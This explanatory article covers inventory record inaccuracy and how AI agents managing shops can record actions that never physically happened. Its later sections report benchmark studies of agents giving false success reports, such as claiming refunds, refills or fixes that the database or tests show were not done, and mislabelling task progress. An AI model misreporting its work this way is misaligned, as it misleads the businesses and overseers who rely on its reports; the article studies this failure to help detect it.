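# Detecting gaps between what an agent records and what physically happened

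## Four accounts of one action

Inventory record inaccuracy is a difference between the quantity of a product recorded in a business's stock system and the quantity physically present. Retail and warehouse researchers have studied it for decades. Shops use the recorded quantity to decide what to reorder and what they can promise customers, and it is wrong more often than most people outside the trade would guess.

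AI agents have introduced a fault similar to this old one. An agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, or by instructing people or machines, and reports what it did. An agent that runs a shop or a warehouse can record an order, a delivery or a shelf refill that never took place. To find such a gap, someone has to compare the record with the physical world. This is difficult because an agent's action leaves more than one record, and the records can conflict with each other as well as with what is on the shelf.

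### The running total

A stock system lists products by stock-keeping unit (SKU), which means one distinct product, such as one brand and size of canned beans. For each SKU it keeps a running total, known in the trade as perpetual inventory. Nobody looks at the shelf to produce this number. Kang and Gershwin (2004), in *Information Inaccuracy in Inventory Systems*, write the rule as

$$\tilde{x}_{k+1} = \tilde{x}_k + h_k - a_k$$

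where $\tilde{x}_k$ is the record at the start of period $k$ (a day, say), $h_k$ is the quantity received in that period and $a_k$ the quantity sold. The physical stock, $x_k$, follows a slightly different rule. If $\ell_k$ stands for the units that disappear without anyone noticing, then

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + h_k - a_k - \ell_k$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first shows that the gap between record and stock grows by $\ell_k$ every period. Suppose the record and the shop both start at 100 cans, then a delivery brings 48, customers buy 40 and a thief takes two. The record now shows 108 cans, but the shop holds 106, and the next day's calculation starts from 108. This happens even if every delivery and sale is recorded correctly, because the first equation has no term for theft. Most inventory models before Kang and Gershwin's assumed that the shop knows its actual stock, $x$, while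 theirs assumes it knows only the recorded stock, $\tilde{x}$.

The systems that small shops use work the same way. Square, a payments company, starts from the last physical count, or from zero if the seller has never counted, and adds all later adjustments. Its guide for programmers, *Inventory API Process Flow*, follows one product through half an hour. The record starts at 100 units, and a sale of three takes it to 97. Two more units are then sold while the till is offline. At 1:30 the seller counts 95 units, and the count replaces the 97. Five minutes later the till reconnects and sends the two sales, stamped 1:20. The system files them before the count and leaves the total at 95. For about ten minutes before the count, the record was two units too high, although nobody had stolen anything or made a mistake.

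Of those entries, only the count involved looking at the goods, and Square warns programmers not to fake one. In its example, an application reads a stock level of 10, subtracts three sales made elsewhere, and posts a "physical count" of seven. Meanwhile, an offline till has sold two units, so five remain. The application calculated seven from the old record, but a physical count is supposed to come from checking the shelf. An agent with access to the same function could easily do this.

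Independent evidence of an outcome is evidence that neither comes from the agent nor passes through it, such as a real count. Reconciliation means comparing a record with this evidence and correcting whichever is wrong.

### How an agent acts, and what it leaves behind

The language model inside an agent only produces text. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the documentation for its Claude models, explains how that text leads to action. A programmer gives the model a list of operations, called tools, with the inputs each one takes. To use a tool, the model writes a structured request. Ordinary software runs the operation and returns the result, and the model then makes another request or writes a final answer. The model can describe sending an email or updating a record, but only a tool can do it, and nothing in this arrangement forces the model's description to match what the tool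 did.

Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* specifies that each request has an identifier, the name of the tool and the input. The result has the same identifier, and a flag if there was an error. The tool-call log consists of these requests and results, stored in order.

People who test agents already separate an agent's log from the effects of its actions. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering article from January 2026, distinguishes the transcript of a test (everything the agent wrote, called and received) from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. An agent may end by writing "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome depends on whether the database contains a reservation. Likewise, a confirmation page in a web shop does not show that the shop has an order.

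For a flight booking the database is a good place to stop, because a reservation more or less *is* an entry in a database. So is a price. A can of beans is not, and with physical goods the database becomes one more description that may be false. That leaves four accounts of any action:

- the report, in which the agent states what it did;
- the tool-call log, with the agent's requests and the results that came back;
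- the business database, with the quantities and events that the stock system now holds;
- the physical outcome, which no software contains and which somebody or something has to observe.

### Twenty-four cans

In an invented example, an agent manages stock for a group of small shops and records 400 physical actions a day: deliveries, shelf refills, transfers between shops, and disposals of damaged goods. Staff, suppliers and a robot carry out all of them. Real trials have used a similar division of labour. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the agent running a small office shop had to email people to ask them to restock and inspect it.

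One of the 400 actions concerns canned beans. The shelf has room for 30 cans. The database correctly lists 6 on the shelf and 60 in the back room. The agent sends a refill task for 24 cans to an employee's handheld device. The employee confirms, and the agent calls a tool that updates the database to 30 cans on the shelf and 36 in the back. The agent then reports that 24 cans were moved to the shelf.

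The table shows this plan and five ways it can go wrong. Every pair of accounts disagrees in at least one row.

| What happened | Agent's report | Tool-call log | Shelf quantity in database | Cans on shelf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The refill goes as planned | 24 moved | success | 30 | 30 |
| The agent reports a refill without calling any tool | 24 moved | no call | 6 | 6 |
| The employee moves the cans and the database changes, but the reply to the agent gets lost | refill failed | timeout | 30 | 30 |
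| The employee moves the cans; the tool takes 24 off the back room, fails to add them to the shelf, and returns "success" | 24 moved | success | 6 | 30 |
| The employee presses "confirm" and leaves the cans in the back room | 24 moved | success | 30 | 6 |
| An employee notices the low shelf and fills it without telling the system | none | no call | 6 | 30 |

A report made without a tool call is a false success, which means the agent reports that a task is done when the state of the system or the world shows that it is not. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) defines the term more narrowly, as a mismatch between the agent's claim and the state of the software environment. That definition covers this row, because the database still has 6, but not the case of the employee who only pressed the button.

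The lost reply and the half-finished update are long-standing problems in systems built from several computers. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes them using a response channel, which carries what the agent receives, and an effect channel, which carries what the action does. It calls a tool atomic if the response accurately describes how the action changed the state. Many tools are not atomic. A timeout can arrive after the server has done the work. A database can return the old value for a while after a change. A compound operation can stop halfway and still return a success code, and another process can change the data after the agent reads it but before the agent acts on it.

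An agent that treats a missing response as a failure will retry the action. In the beans example, a second update would give a shelf quantity of 54 on a shelf with room for 30. Mansoor and colleagues have the software query the database before any retry and test for every effect the action should have had, since a half-finished update can pass a test that only checks whether a record exists. This is a sound way to make the log agree with the database. However, their two test tasks are activating a customer and recording an invoice, which both happen entirely in the database. With the beans, the same check would pass in the row where the employee pressed "confirm" and walked away.

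In that row, the log contains every request and its genuine result, and the tool had its intended effect on the database, but the cans are still in the back room. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) describes the same problem in computer networks. A network can easily acknowledge that it delivered a message, but the sender wants to know whether the recipient acted on it. Much can go wrong between delivery and action, so only the recipient can confirm the action. In a shop, the recipient is a person standing at a shelf, and the software's only contact with that person is a button. Better logging of the steps before the button press therefore cannot show whether the person moved the cans.

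Pressing the button may not even record an observation. Oracle's *In Store Replenishment*, a manual for store software, describes pick lists that calculate how much to move by subtracting the recorded shelf quantity from the shelf's capacity, limited by the stock available. For the beans that gives 30 − 6 = 24. The employee can type in the quantity actually picked, or choose an option that copies the suggested quantities into the "actual" field, and then confirm the list. With the copy option, the 24 recorded as picked is the software's own calculation. Another setting raises the recorded shelf quantities to capacity at the end of the day, as far as stock allows, without any input from an employee. That suits a shop whose staff fill the shelves every evening, but if they miss an evening, the software still records the shelves as filled.

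Agreement between the report, the log and the database is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three may repeat a single figure. The agent bases its report on the tool's result, and the database figure comes from the tool's input.

The robot can also record successes during a task that fails, even though it has sensors and is there when the cans move. *RUIBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that control robots, shows that each action can succeed while the task as a whole fails. For example, a shop robot could close its gripper, extend its arm and open the gripper again, log all three actions as successes, and still drop the can behind the shelf.

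### Overstated and understated, state and event

The gaps in the table are either overstatements, where the record includes stock that is not there or an action that did not happen, or understatements, where it omits stock that exists or an action that happened. In Square's example of an overstatement, the system lists 98 blue shirts but the shop has 95. Retail papers that subtract the record from the count call this a negative inaccuracy, which is easy to mistake for an understatement. Robot research uses similar terms for claims about actions. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), an overclaim is a claim of success for an attempt that failed, and an underclaim is a claim of failure for one that succeeded.

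A single false action can produce both errors. When the employee leaves the 24 cans in the back room, the records overstate the shelf stock by 24 and understate the back-room stock by 24. The shelf holds six cans, but the shop's total of 66 is correct, so anyone who checks only the total for each SKU will miss both errors.

Correcting the count in one of the two places can also introduce an error in the other. In an example from Oracle's manual, an item has 100 units recorded in the back room and 3 on the shop floor, and an employee scans 10 on the floor. Under one option, the software sets the floor to 10 and the back room to 93, so that the total stays at 103. Nobody has counted the back room, and the 93 is wrong if the extra 7 units came from a delivery that nobody entered.

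A stock record describes a state, such as 30 cans being on the shelf now, while an agent's report describes an event, such as 24 cans having moved this morning. This difference also affects what a check can establish. Auditors make the same distinction. Under *AS 1105*, the audit evidence standard of the PCAOB, the US board that oversees company audits, a company's management asserts that its assets "exist at a given date" and that its recorded transactions "have occurred during a given period". Both assertions guard against overstatement. A separate assertion, completeness, guards against understatement by stating that the financial statements include all the transactions and accounts they should.

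A state can still be measured the next day, although sales may have changed it slightly, but an event is over by then. Suppose someone counts the bean shelf on Friday and finds six cans. If the till has sold none since the supposed refill on Tuesday, the refill probably never happened, although theft would leave the same evidence. If the till has sold 24, that refill or another one must have taken place, because six cans cannot supply 24 sales. Since the count is the same in both cases, we need the sales records to distinguish them.

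The recorded state can also be correct when the recorded events are false. If the agent records a delivery of 24 cans that never arrived and misses a transfer of 24 cans from another shop, the stock figure is still exact, but the business pays a supplier for cans it never received.

Reconciliation can correct the recorded state and still add an event that may not have happened. When a count differs from the running total, Square's system generates an adjustment to cover the difference. For the blue shirts, it moves three units from "in stock" to "waste", the category for damaged or lost goods. But nobody saw the shirts get damaged or lost, and a customer may have bought them when the till failed to record the sale. The new total of 95 is right either way, because it comes from counting the shirts on the rail. Some events that an agent reports, such as a noon check of the fridge temperature,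 leave nothing to count afterwards.

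## How often stock records are wrong, and why

The same stock records can look perfect or entirely wrong depending on the measure used, so a published error rate means little without its measure. Glock, Syntetos and Rekik (2025), in *On the measurement of inventory record inaccuracies*, searched the research literature for such measures and interviewed 25 retail executives about the ones their companies use. They found 37 papers that measure inaccuracy. A few use two or three measures, for a total of 47 uses.

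### Six scores for three records

One of their examples has three products. The stock system lists 10, 50 and 100 units, and the shop holds 12, 49 and 99. The error for product $i$ is the physical stock minus the record:

$$e_i = x_i - \tilde{x}_i$$

A positive error means the record is lower than the actual stock, and a negative error means it is higher. Here the errors are +2, −1 and −1. The table shows six ways of scoring them.

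| Measure | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | add the errors | 0 units |
| Absolute | add the sizes of the errors, ignoring the signs | 4 units |
| Binary | share of records with any error | 3 of 3 wrong |
| Binary, tolerance of 2 units | share of records off by more than 2 units | 0 of 3 wrong |
| Binary, tolerance of 10% | share of records off by more than 10% of the recorded quantity | 1 of 3 wrong |
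| Percentage | average size of the error as a share of the recorded quantity | 7.7% |

The signed total is zero although every record is wrong. An accountant may still want this total, at least in money, because it shows whether the stock as a whole is worth what the books show. It doesn't help with restocking, because the software orders each product separately. One retailer told Glock and colleagues that half the articles could have too much stock and half too little, so that "they just balance each other out". That was acceptable for the company's finances, but for replenishment it measured each article in each branch.

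Researchers most often use binary measures. In 17 of the 47 uses, they report the share of records that are exactly right or wrong, and in another six they allow a tolerance. Only 9 of the 47 show the direction of the error, which matters because an overstated record delays the next order, while an understated one triggers an order the shop does not need.

Tolerances are reasonable in principle, because a shop that sells hundreds of cans of beans has little reason to act on a difference of five. But a tolerance of two units is 20% of a stock of 10 and only 2% of a stock of 100, so Glock and colleagues advise against one fixed number for all products. They prefer a percentage of the physical stock, although most retailers and researchers base it on the recorded quantity.

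Percentage errors also depend on whether the difference is divided by the record or by the physical stock. If the record shows 4 units and the shop has 6, the error is 50% of the record. If the record shows 6 and the shop has 4, the error is 33%. Dividing by the record therefore makes overstatements look milder than understatements of the same size. Dividing by the physical stock reverses this bias, but it is impossible when the stock is zero. In *Investigating the Effects of Daily Inventory Record Inaccuracy in Multichannel Retailing*, Kull, Barratt and colleagues (2013) had a wrong record and no stock in 1.1% of their observations, and entered the error as zero. A record of six units for an empty shelf would then count as accurate, even though all six are phantom stock.

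Retailers also use a measure called shrink, which divides the missing units by the units sold. If the record shows 10 units but the shop has 9, and it sold 10 that week, shrink is 10%. If the shop has 11, the usual formula leaves the product out. Shrink measures loss, so a shop with low shrink can still have many records that understate its stock.

### What the counts found

DeHoratius and Raman (2008), in *Inventory Record Inaccuracy*, examined nearly 370,000 records from 37 stores of one retailer. They found that 65% were inaccurate.

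Kang and Gershwin describe a different company, a global retailer that counts everything in its stores at least once a year. On average, 51% of a store's records matched the count exactly. The best store had between 70% and 75% of its records right, and one store had two thirds wrong. Counting records within five units as accurate raises the average to 76%, so about a quarter of the records were off by six units or more. For most products, an error that large is more than a trivial miscount.

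The most detailed figures come from groceries. Rekik, Oliva and colleagues (2025), in *Inventory record inaccuracy in grocery retailing*, studied 11 British stores of an upmarket supermarket chain, with about 24,000 SKUs and 140,000 records. An outside company counted the stock, starting in the back room, moving to the slow-selling parts of the shop floor just before closing, and finishing outside business hours. The records were accurate for 35.3% of items, overstated the stock of 39.4% and understated the stock of 25.3%.

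Overstated records were too high by 5.9 units on average, and understated ones were too low by 6.6. These errors largely cancel, so the signed average across all records is only −0.66 units, while the absolute average is about 4. A manager who saw only the signed average would conclude that the typical record was off by less than one unit. Although 90% of all errors were within 10 units, one record was 873 units too high and another was 1,384 too low.

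These rates probably understate how often the record for a particular *shelf* is wrong. Before each grocery count, a team tidied the store and returned misplaced goods that were easy to spot. The researchers then compared one total per product and store, so 24 cans in the back room instead of on the shelf would not have counted as an error.

The share of records with any error depends on how long the records have had to drift since the last count, so 65% is not a constant of retailing, even though two studies of very different shops arrived at almost the same number. In the grocery stores, the gap between counts ranged from 91 to 244 days. Each study also covers a single company. Still, the three together show that large retailers with automated ordering can run for months on records of which half or more are wrong.

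### How a record goes wrong

Kang and Gershwin sort the causes into four groups. They consider stock loss the most important for many products. It covers theft by customers, staff and suppliers, food eaten in the shop, and goods that spoil or break. A loss makes the record wrong only if nobody enters it. When an employee throws out six dented cans and writes them off, the record and the stock both fall by six.

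In one unusually direct measurement of unrecorded loss, observers visited dozens of North American stores and set the record for one manufacturer's best-selling product to match the stock. They then counted the product once a week for eight weeks. By the end, the stores had less than their records showed, by an average of 5% of the quantity sold. Losses vary widely between products. At one supermarket chain, known and unknown losses together came to 1.14% of sales, but the figure was 5% for razor blades and 8% for batteries, which are small, valuable and easy to steal.

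The second group is transaction errors, which occur when goods enter or leave. If a supplier sends 46 cans with a delivery note for 48 and the clerk doesn't count them, the record will be two cans too high. If the supplier sends 50, it will be two cans too low. At the till, a customer may buy one can of tomato soup and one of lentil soup at the same price, and a hurried cashier may scan the tomato soup twice. The customer pays the right amount and the total number of cans in the system is correct, but the tomato record is one can too low and the lentil record one too high.

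Goods can also be in the building but in the wrong place. A customer picks up a can of beans, changes their mind and leaves it among the shampoo. The record still includes the can, which is technically correct, but no other customer is likely to buy it. If someone counting stock misses the can and lowers the record, the record will be too low once an employee puts the can back. Misplacement can therefore cause an error in either direction, depending on when somebody counts and what they find.

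Misidentified products make up the last group. A supplier might put chickpea labels on 24 cans of beans. The clerk books them in as beans from the delivery note, but the till scans the labels and records chickpea sales. Once all 24 are sold, the bean record is 24 too high and the chickpea record is 24 too low, even though every scan worked properly. Staff can cause the same errors by attaching the wrong label, and people counting stock sometimes confuse two products.

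Of the four causes, only unnoticed loss always makes the record too high, so Kang and Gershwin treat persistent overstatement as a sign that loss is the main cause. The grocery figures partly fit this, since overstated records were more common than understated ones. But a quarter of the grocery records were understated, which theft cannot cause, so some other error must have outweighed any theft of those products. Kang and Gershwin think it almost impossible to divide a store's total error among its causes, because a count shows only the combined effect of everything that happened since the last one.

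### Where customers never touch the goods

Stock records in warehouses and distribution centres are also wrong at times, though the errors found there differ from those found in shops. There are no customers to shoplift or leave items in the wrong place, but staff can still steal, misplace, mislabel and miscount stock.

Kull and colleagues studied an American clothing retailer's distribution centre, which kept separate stocks for shops and online customers. The company had counted every product two weeks before the study began. The researchers chose 27 products held in both stocks, giving 54 records. At least two people counted the goods each morning before work started, for ten consecutive working days. Of the 54 records, 46 (85%) were wrong on at least one day.

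This figure is not comparable with the 65% from shops. It covers ten days instead of one, the products were not a random sample, and many had hundreds of units in stock, which made an exact match harder to achieve. It does show how quickly errors can return after a full count, and that some of them are brief. For five of the records, the reported average and standard deviation fit a simple pattern: nine correct days, and one day on which the system showed zero although the goods were there. Someone who counted only on that day would have found a huge error that was gone the next day.

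On average, the records were slightly too low, by 2.3% of the physical stock for online orders and 0.7% for shop orders. (Kull and colleagues subtract the count from the record, the reverse of the convention above, so their negative numbers mean understatement.) The 0.7% is tiny beside the differences between products, but the researchers have a plausible explanation for why the records err on the low side. When a record is too high, a worker eventually goes to collect the goods, finds an empty location and reports it, so the record gets corrected. When a record is too low, nobody makes a wasted trip, and the error remains.

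In a supermarket, the person who finds an empty shelf is often a customer, who may buy something else or leave. Neither response corrects the stock record. Some of the retailers that Glock and colleagues interviewed scan their shelves for gaps every day or every week and investigate them, but an overstated record stays uncorrected until someone does this. Along with theft by customers, this delay may help to explain why overstated records outnumbered understated ones in the grocery stores but not in this warehouse.

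Rekik, Syntetos and Glock (2019), in *Modelling (and learning from) inventory inaccuracies in e-retailing/B2B contexts*, obtained 25 months of correction logs from two businesses that sell from warehouses. One, a European spare-parts centre for a Japanese electronics manufacturer, had about 70,000 products and mostly corrected its records when a customer complained that promised goods had not arrived. The other, a British wholesaler of valves and similar parts, had about 3,000 products and inspected its stock regularly.

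The spare-parts centre logged about 1,100 corrections, or one for every 64 products. The wholesaler logged more than 1,500, or one for every two products. The lower rate doesn't show that the spare-parts centre had better records, because the centre waited for complaints, and customers complain about missing goods but not about surplus goods they were never offered. The paper reports that the centre's discrepancies were all overstatements, although the average it lists for receiving errors has the opposite sign. The wholesaler looked for errors, so it found them in both directions.

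Staff often wrote a reason for the correction in the logs. These reasons include deliveries of the wrong item, missing boxes, mistakes in packing or in assembling kits, transport damage and split shipments. These problems all arise when somebody receives, moves or dispatches goods, or enters the result in the computer, so they can occur without a customer in the building.

### Which products have the worst records

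DeHoratius and Raman found that 2.7% of the variance in errors lay between stores, 26.4% between product categories, and the remaining 70% or so between individual products within the same category and store. A manager who knows a product's store and category therefore still knows little about how wrong its record is.

For their 11 grocery stores, Rekik and colleagues used a regression to estimate how the absolute error of a record changes with each feature of the product when the others stay the same. Most of the variables are in logarithms, so each coefficient is approximately the percentage change in the error for a 1% change in the feature. The coefficient for average stock is 0.521, so doubling the stock multiplies the expected error by about $2^{0.521} \approx 1.43$. The table converts the other coefficients in the same way.

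| Difference between two otherwise similar products | Approximate difference in the size of the error |
|---|---|
| Twice the average stock | 43% larger |
| Twice as many deliveries since the last count | 4% larger |
| Twice the daily sales | 3% larger |
| Perishable instead of long-lasting | 6% larger |
| Twice the price | 5% smaller |

Stock level is by far the strongest of these. More units mean more trips between the back room and the shelf, more opened cases and more items that someone can misplace, miscount or steal. Deliveries matter because each time staff must check a quantity, move the goods and update the record, often in a hurry. Perishable goods need more handling between deliveries, as staff rotate them so that the oldest sell first, check dates, mark down prices and throw out what has expired. If someone throws out a tray of salads and forgets to enter it, the record shows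 more stock than the store has.

The lower error for expensive products may reflect greater care. But a high price doesn't guarantee an accurate record, because it also gives people a reason to steal the product, as with razor blades.

A shop cannot always change one feature alone. More frequent, smaller deliveries, for example, also lower the average stock. By these estimates, going from weekly to daily deliveries would make errors about 12% larger. If the change also halved the average stock, that would reduce errors by about 30%, for a net reduction of roughly a fifth. This is only arithmetic on correlations, and the study did not test such a change, but it suggests that frequent restocking is not harmful in itself.

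Store differences and product features together explain only 27% of the variation in the model. The model omits staffing, which may explain some of the rest. Rekik and colleagues cite work by Chuang and Oliva on five stores, in which full-time staff reduced record errors but part-time staff did not.

Stock records should become less accurate as time passes since the last audit, because each unnoticed loss leaves an error in the record until someone counts the stock. DeHoratius and Raman found that auditing practices reduce inaccuracy. But in the grocery regression, the coefficient on time since the last audit is −0.066, which taken literally means that records improve the longer nobody checks them. This estimate is not reliable. The retailer counts whole stores at a time, so every product in a store has the same number of days since its last count, and the model cannot separate the effect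 of time from other differences between stores. The retailer also schedules counts partly according to theft risk and stock turnover. If it counts the stores most prone to errors most often, short intervals will coincide with large errors even though counting helps.

### Why promoted products did slightly better

In the grocery data, products with more days on promotion have slightly smaller errors once the regression accounts for sales, stock and deliveries, even though promotions bring in more customers, empty the shelves faster and force staff to restock more often. In the raw data, these products have slightly larger errors (the correlation is 0.03).

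Rekik and colleagues attribute this to the extra work a promotion involves. When a product goes on offer, staff change its price tags, build and later remove a display, and check that there is enough stock. If a manufacturer pays for part of the discount, the retailer also needs auditable sales figures. These tasks lead people to compare the product with its record, and they find errors as they do so. A product at its normal price may go for months without this attention.

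The effect is small. The study reports a 1.2% difference between promoted and unpromoted products, but its variable is the *number of days* on promotion, so the estimate may apply to each day. The effect is no longer statistically significant when errors are measured as a percentage of physical stock. That version also leaves out 1.7% of the records, because the shop had no stock of some products and the percentage could not be calculated. The explanation fits this retailer's procedures, but the study includes no direct observation of the checks, and a chain that supervises its promotions less might see the opposite result.

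### From handling goods to logging actions

Each time someone handles goods, the record can go wrong, and even a low error rate adds up over many events. The grocery data allow a rough calculation. An average product sold 1.89 units a day, and counts were about 151 days apart, which makes some 286 sales. Adding 20 deliveries gives 306 events. Suppose each event has the same small chance $p$ of making the record wrong, and later errors never happen to cancel earlier ones. The probability that the record is still right at the next count is

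$$(1-p)^{306}$$

This equals 35.3%, the share of records that were accurate, when $p$ is about 0.0034, or one error in 300 events. Staff could handle 299 of every 300 events correctly and still leave about two thirds of the records wrong.

The calculation is crude, because products do not all sell at the average rate and theft causes errors without any recorded event. Errors also may not grow in proportion to events. In the regression, doubling the deliveries increased the size of the errors by only 4%. In both cases, though, more events go with more error, and the same should hold for an AI agent. The agent in the invented example records 400 physical actions a day. At one error in 300 actions, it would add more than one false entry on an average day and about 40 in a month. An agent's real error rate could be far higher or lower than a supermarket's, but even a rate that sounds excellent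 for a single action can still produce false records regularly.

Daily totals might not reveal these errors. Suppose the agent records a refill of 24 cans of beans, but the employee fills the chickpea shelf by mistake. The totals for cans moved and cans on the shelves are still correct, but the bean record is 24 too high and the chickpea record 24 too low. The double-scanned soup caused the same kind of error on a smaller scale. Someone checking the agent would need to compare individual entries with the shelves and count overstatements and understatements separately.

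Tolerances are also harder to justify for an agent's log than for a stock record. A delivery of 46 cans instead of 48 may be close enough for a shop that sells hundreds. But if the log contains a delivery that never arrived, the entry is false even if the order was for only two cans and the error falls within the shop's tolerance.

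## How agents come to report actions that never happened

Several things can cause an agent to log a delivery that never arrived. Only some of them leave evidence in the software, so where to look for the error depends on the cause.

### Five routes to a false report

An agent may report an action without having called a tool. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* describes an airline agent that tells a customer it has updated a reservation and refunded $686, but the database has no record of this.

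An agent can also report success after a call fails. Suppose the tool rejects the refill task for 24 cans because the employee's handheld device is switched off. The tool returns an error flag, but the agent still reports the cans as moved. Agents can also overlook evidence of failure in results that have no error flag. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) describes a run in which an agent had to fix a slow internet connection. The agent measured 27.5 megabits per second when the task required at least 200, then called the function that declares the job finished.

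Sometimes an agent only looks things up and then claims to have changed something. AppWorld is a benchmark of simulated apps for email, payments, music and shopping, in which many agents end a task by writing "success" or "fail" to a database. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* found that the best predictors of a false "success" in AppWorld were sequences of calls that only read data, such as fetching the same payment history several times. An agent managing a shop could likewise check the stock of beans, look up the supplier's price and report an order that it never sent, leaving a log full of successful calls, none of which placed the order.

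In other cases the database changes but a person, supplier or robot does not act. Examples include the employee who pressed "confirm" and left the beans in the back room, and a supplier who accepts an order and never ships it.

Finally, the agent may assume that a scheduled event took place. If a supplier promises 48 cans for Tuesday at nine, an agent could add them to the stock at nine while the van is still on the motorway. Oracle's end-of-day setting similarly raises recorded shelf quantities to capacity on the assumption that the evening refill happened. Schedules can fail for ordinary reasons. An AI agent managing a San Francisco shop neglected to schedule any staff for opening day, according to a Business Insider article cited by RetailWire.

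A database check can expose a false report if the agent skipped the call, misread the result or read data without changing it. If an employee or supplier didn't act, or the agent recorded a delivery as received because it was scheduled, the database matches the report, and only a check of the shelf reveals the error. Published error rates come from tests run entirely in software, so they cover only the false reports that a database can expose.

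### Which percentage an auditor needs

One of these tests is tau2-bench, in which an agent serves a simulated customer of an airline, a shop or a telecom company. After each run, software compares the final state of the environment with the state the task required. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* covers 9,876 runs by eight AI models, and 1,730 of those runs failed.

The study sorts these failures by searching the agent's last message for certain phrases. "Has been processed" indicates a false success, while "I cannot" or "transferring you to a human" indicates an honest failure. A message with both kinds of phrase, or neither, is ambiguous. The search found 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 ambiguous cases. A human reader checked 100 of the cases labeled false successes against the full run and agreed with the label in 92.

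The 616 false successes are 36% of the failures but 6% of all runs. The table also shows them as a share of success reports, assuming every successful run ended with a success report.

| Customer's company | Runs | Failures | False successes | Share of failures | Share of runs | Share of success reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline or shop | 5,826 | 1,288 | 601 | 47% | 10% | 12% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 15 | 3% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
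| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 616 | 36% | 6% | 7% |

A developer may want the 36%, because it shows how often an agent that has failed claims success. An auditor has the success reports but doesn't yet know which runs failed, so the more useful figure is the share of success reports that are false, here 7%. Counting every ambiguous message as a claim of success would raise this to 11%. When most runs succeed, false success reports as a share of all runs are a reasonable substitute.

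One kind of percentage can also change without the other. If an agent failed half as often but reported its failures no more accurately, the 36% would stay the same, while the share of false success reports would fall by about half.

At a rate of 7%, the 400 daily actions in the invented example would produce 28 false reports a day, compared with one or two at the error rate estimated for supermarket staff. That rate is probably too high for simple actions, because each tau2-bench run is a whole conversation and may require several changes. The label depends on the closing words and the final state, so it may also cover some runs in which the agent did something real but wrong, such as refunding the wrong order. However, tau2-bench doesn't include physical errors, such as someone leaving a box of cans in the back room, which could cause more false reports.

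### Differences between models

Across eight models, the share of failures that the agent reported as successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. It was roughly 30–35% for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 40–50% for Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and GLM-5, and near the top of the range for Qwen3.5.

This range doesn't show which model makes the most false reports. A model that fails 5 runs in 100 and reports success in 79% of those failures produces about four false reports, the same number as a model that fails 30 runs in 100 and reports success in 13% of those failures. A shop choosing between the two would also need their failure rates.

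Qwen3-Max-Thinking writes out its reasoning before it answers. In its false successes, the model explained why the requested action should have worked, without checking whether it had. Its reasoning in these runs averaged 1,274 characters, compared with 486 for the other models. This is one model on one benchmark, so it doesn't show that reasoning makes false reports more likely, but it does show that a model can reason at length and still report success without checking the database.

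The AppWorld results are worse, though they come from much older models (GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder). Two of the four agent designs wrote "success" all 2,602 times they wrote a status. The study leaves these designs out because a status that never varies carries no information. The other two sometimes wrote "fail", but they wrote "success" in 76% of the failed runs where they gave a status. By the study's counts, about 71% of their "success" entries were false.

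False claims were most common on the easiest AppWorld tasks, where they made up 88% of failures with a status, compared with 70% on the hardest. They were also more common in the music app (94.5%) than in the shopping app (65.2%), where many tasks require an order or a payment. The study suggests that failures are harder to hide when the task requires a concrete change like these.

### When the customer can see the result

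Telecom has by far the lowest rate of false success in tau2-bench, at only 3% of its failures. In the airline and shop tasks, only the agent can change the state of the environment, but in telecom the simulated customer also has some control and can check the state independently.

An agent may be less likely to claim a repair when the customer can reply that the phone still doesn't work. The reply also gives the agent information it would otherwise lack, so it could make fewer false claims without being more honest. But the evidence comes from one domain, telecom, with 15 false successes, and telecom differs from the other domains in more than the customer's role. For example, its benchmark includes 20 tasks that the agent should hand over to a human, and the study's phrase search counts a message about a handover as an honest failure. If telecom agents attempt more handovers for any reason,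 their measured honesty goes up. A proper test would run the same tasks with and without a customer who can see the result.

### A test in which no agent admitted failure

One programmer ran a browser agent 160 times, on four tasks with two models, Mistral Small and gpt-oss-120b. After each run, software checked the web page against a success condition that the programmer had fixed in advance and hidden from the agent. The agent succeeded in 64 runs, falsely reported success in 91, and never reported a failure. The other five runs reached the step limit without a conclusion.

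The rate of false reports depended heavily on the task. Both models logged in to a website correctly in all 20 attempts. On a task that required counting elements, Mistral Small made 18 false reports in 20 runs and gpt-oss-120b made 20. On a deletion task, Mistral Small made 12 and gpt-oss-120b made two. A different set of tasks could therefore have produced almost any overall rate. Nobody else has repeated the test.

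The agents could report failure when it was obvious. In a separate condition, the programmer ended the session partway through the login task, and Mistral Small reported the problem in 18 of 20 runs. This suggests that agents may report failures like a broken connection, but there is no such obvious sign when an employee leaves cans in the back room without telling the agent.

An agent can also make a false report because it completed an action and then undid it before reporting. In an earlier version of the test, an agent using Llama 3.3 70B logged in and correctly took the "Logout" link as evidence of success. It then clicked the link, which logged it out, and cited the "Login" link that had reappeared as evidence that it was logged in.

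### Newer models and reports of unfinished work

All these false-success rates come from models that newer ones have since surpassed. Wang and colleagues tested some newer models in September 2026, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, but they measured reports of progress during a task, not final claims of success.

Researchers used the telecom tasks from tau2-bench and told the agent to end each message to the customer with one of four tags, showing whether it was still gathering information, was ready to act, had changed something but not finished, or had completed the task. To find the correct tag, software replayed the conversation up to that message in a fresh copy of the environment and checked the resulting state. The software couldn't distinguish between gathering information and being ready, so it accepted either tag before the first change.

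GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 chose a correct tag at least 90% of the time before acting and 87–89% of the time after completion, but only 6–12% of the time in between. Among the five models that did worst in the middle of a task, 82–90% of the wrong mid-task tags understated the agent's progress by naming a stage it had already passed, and the other 10–18% marked the task complete too early.

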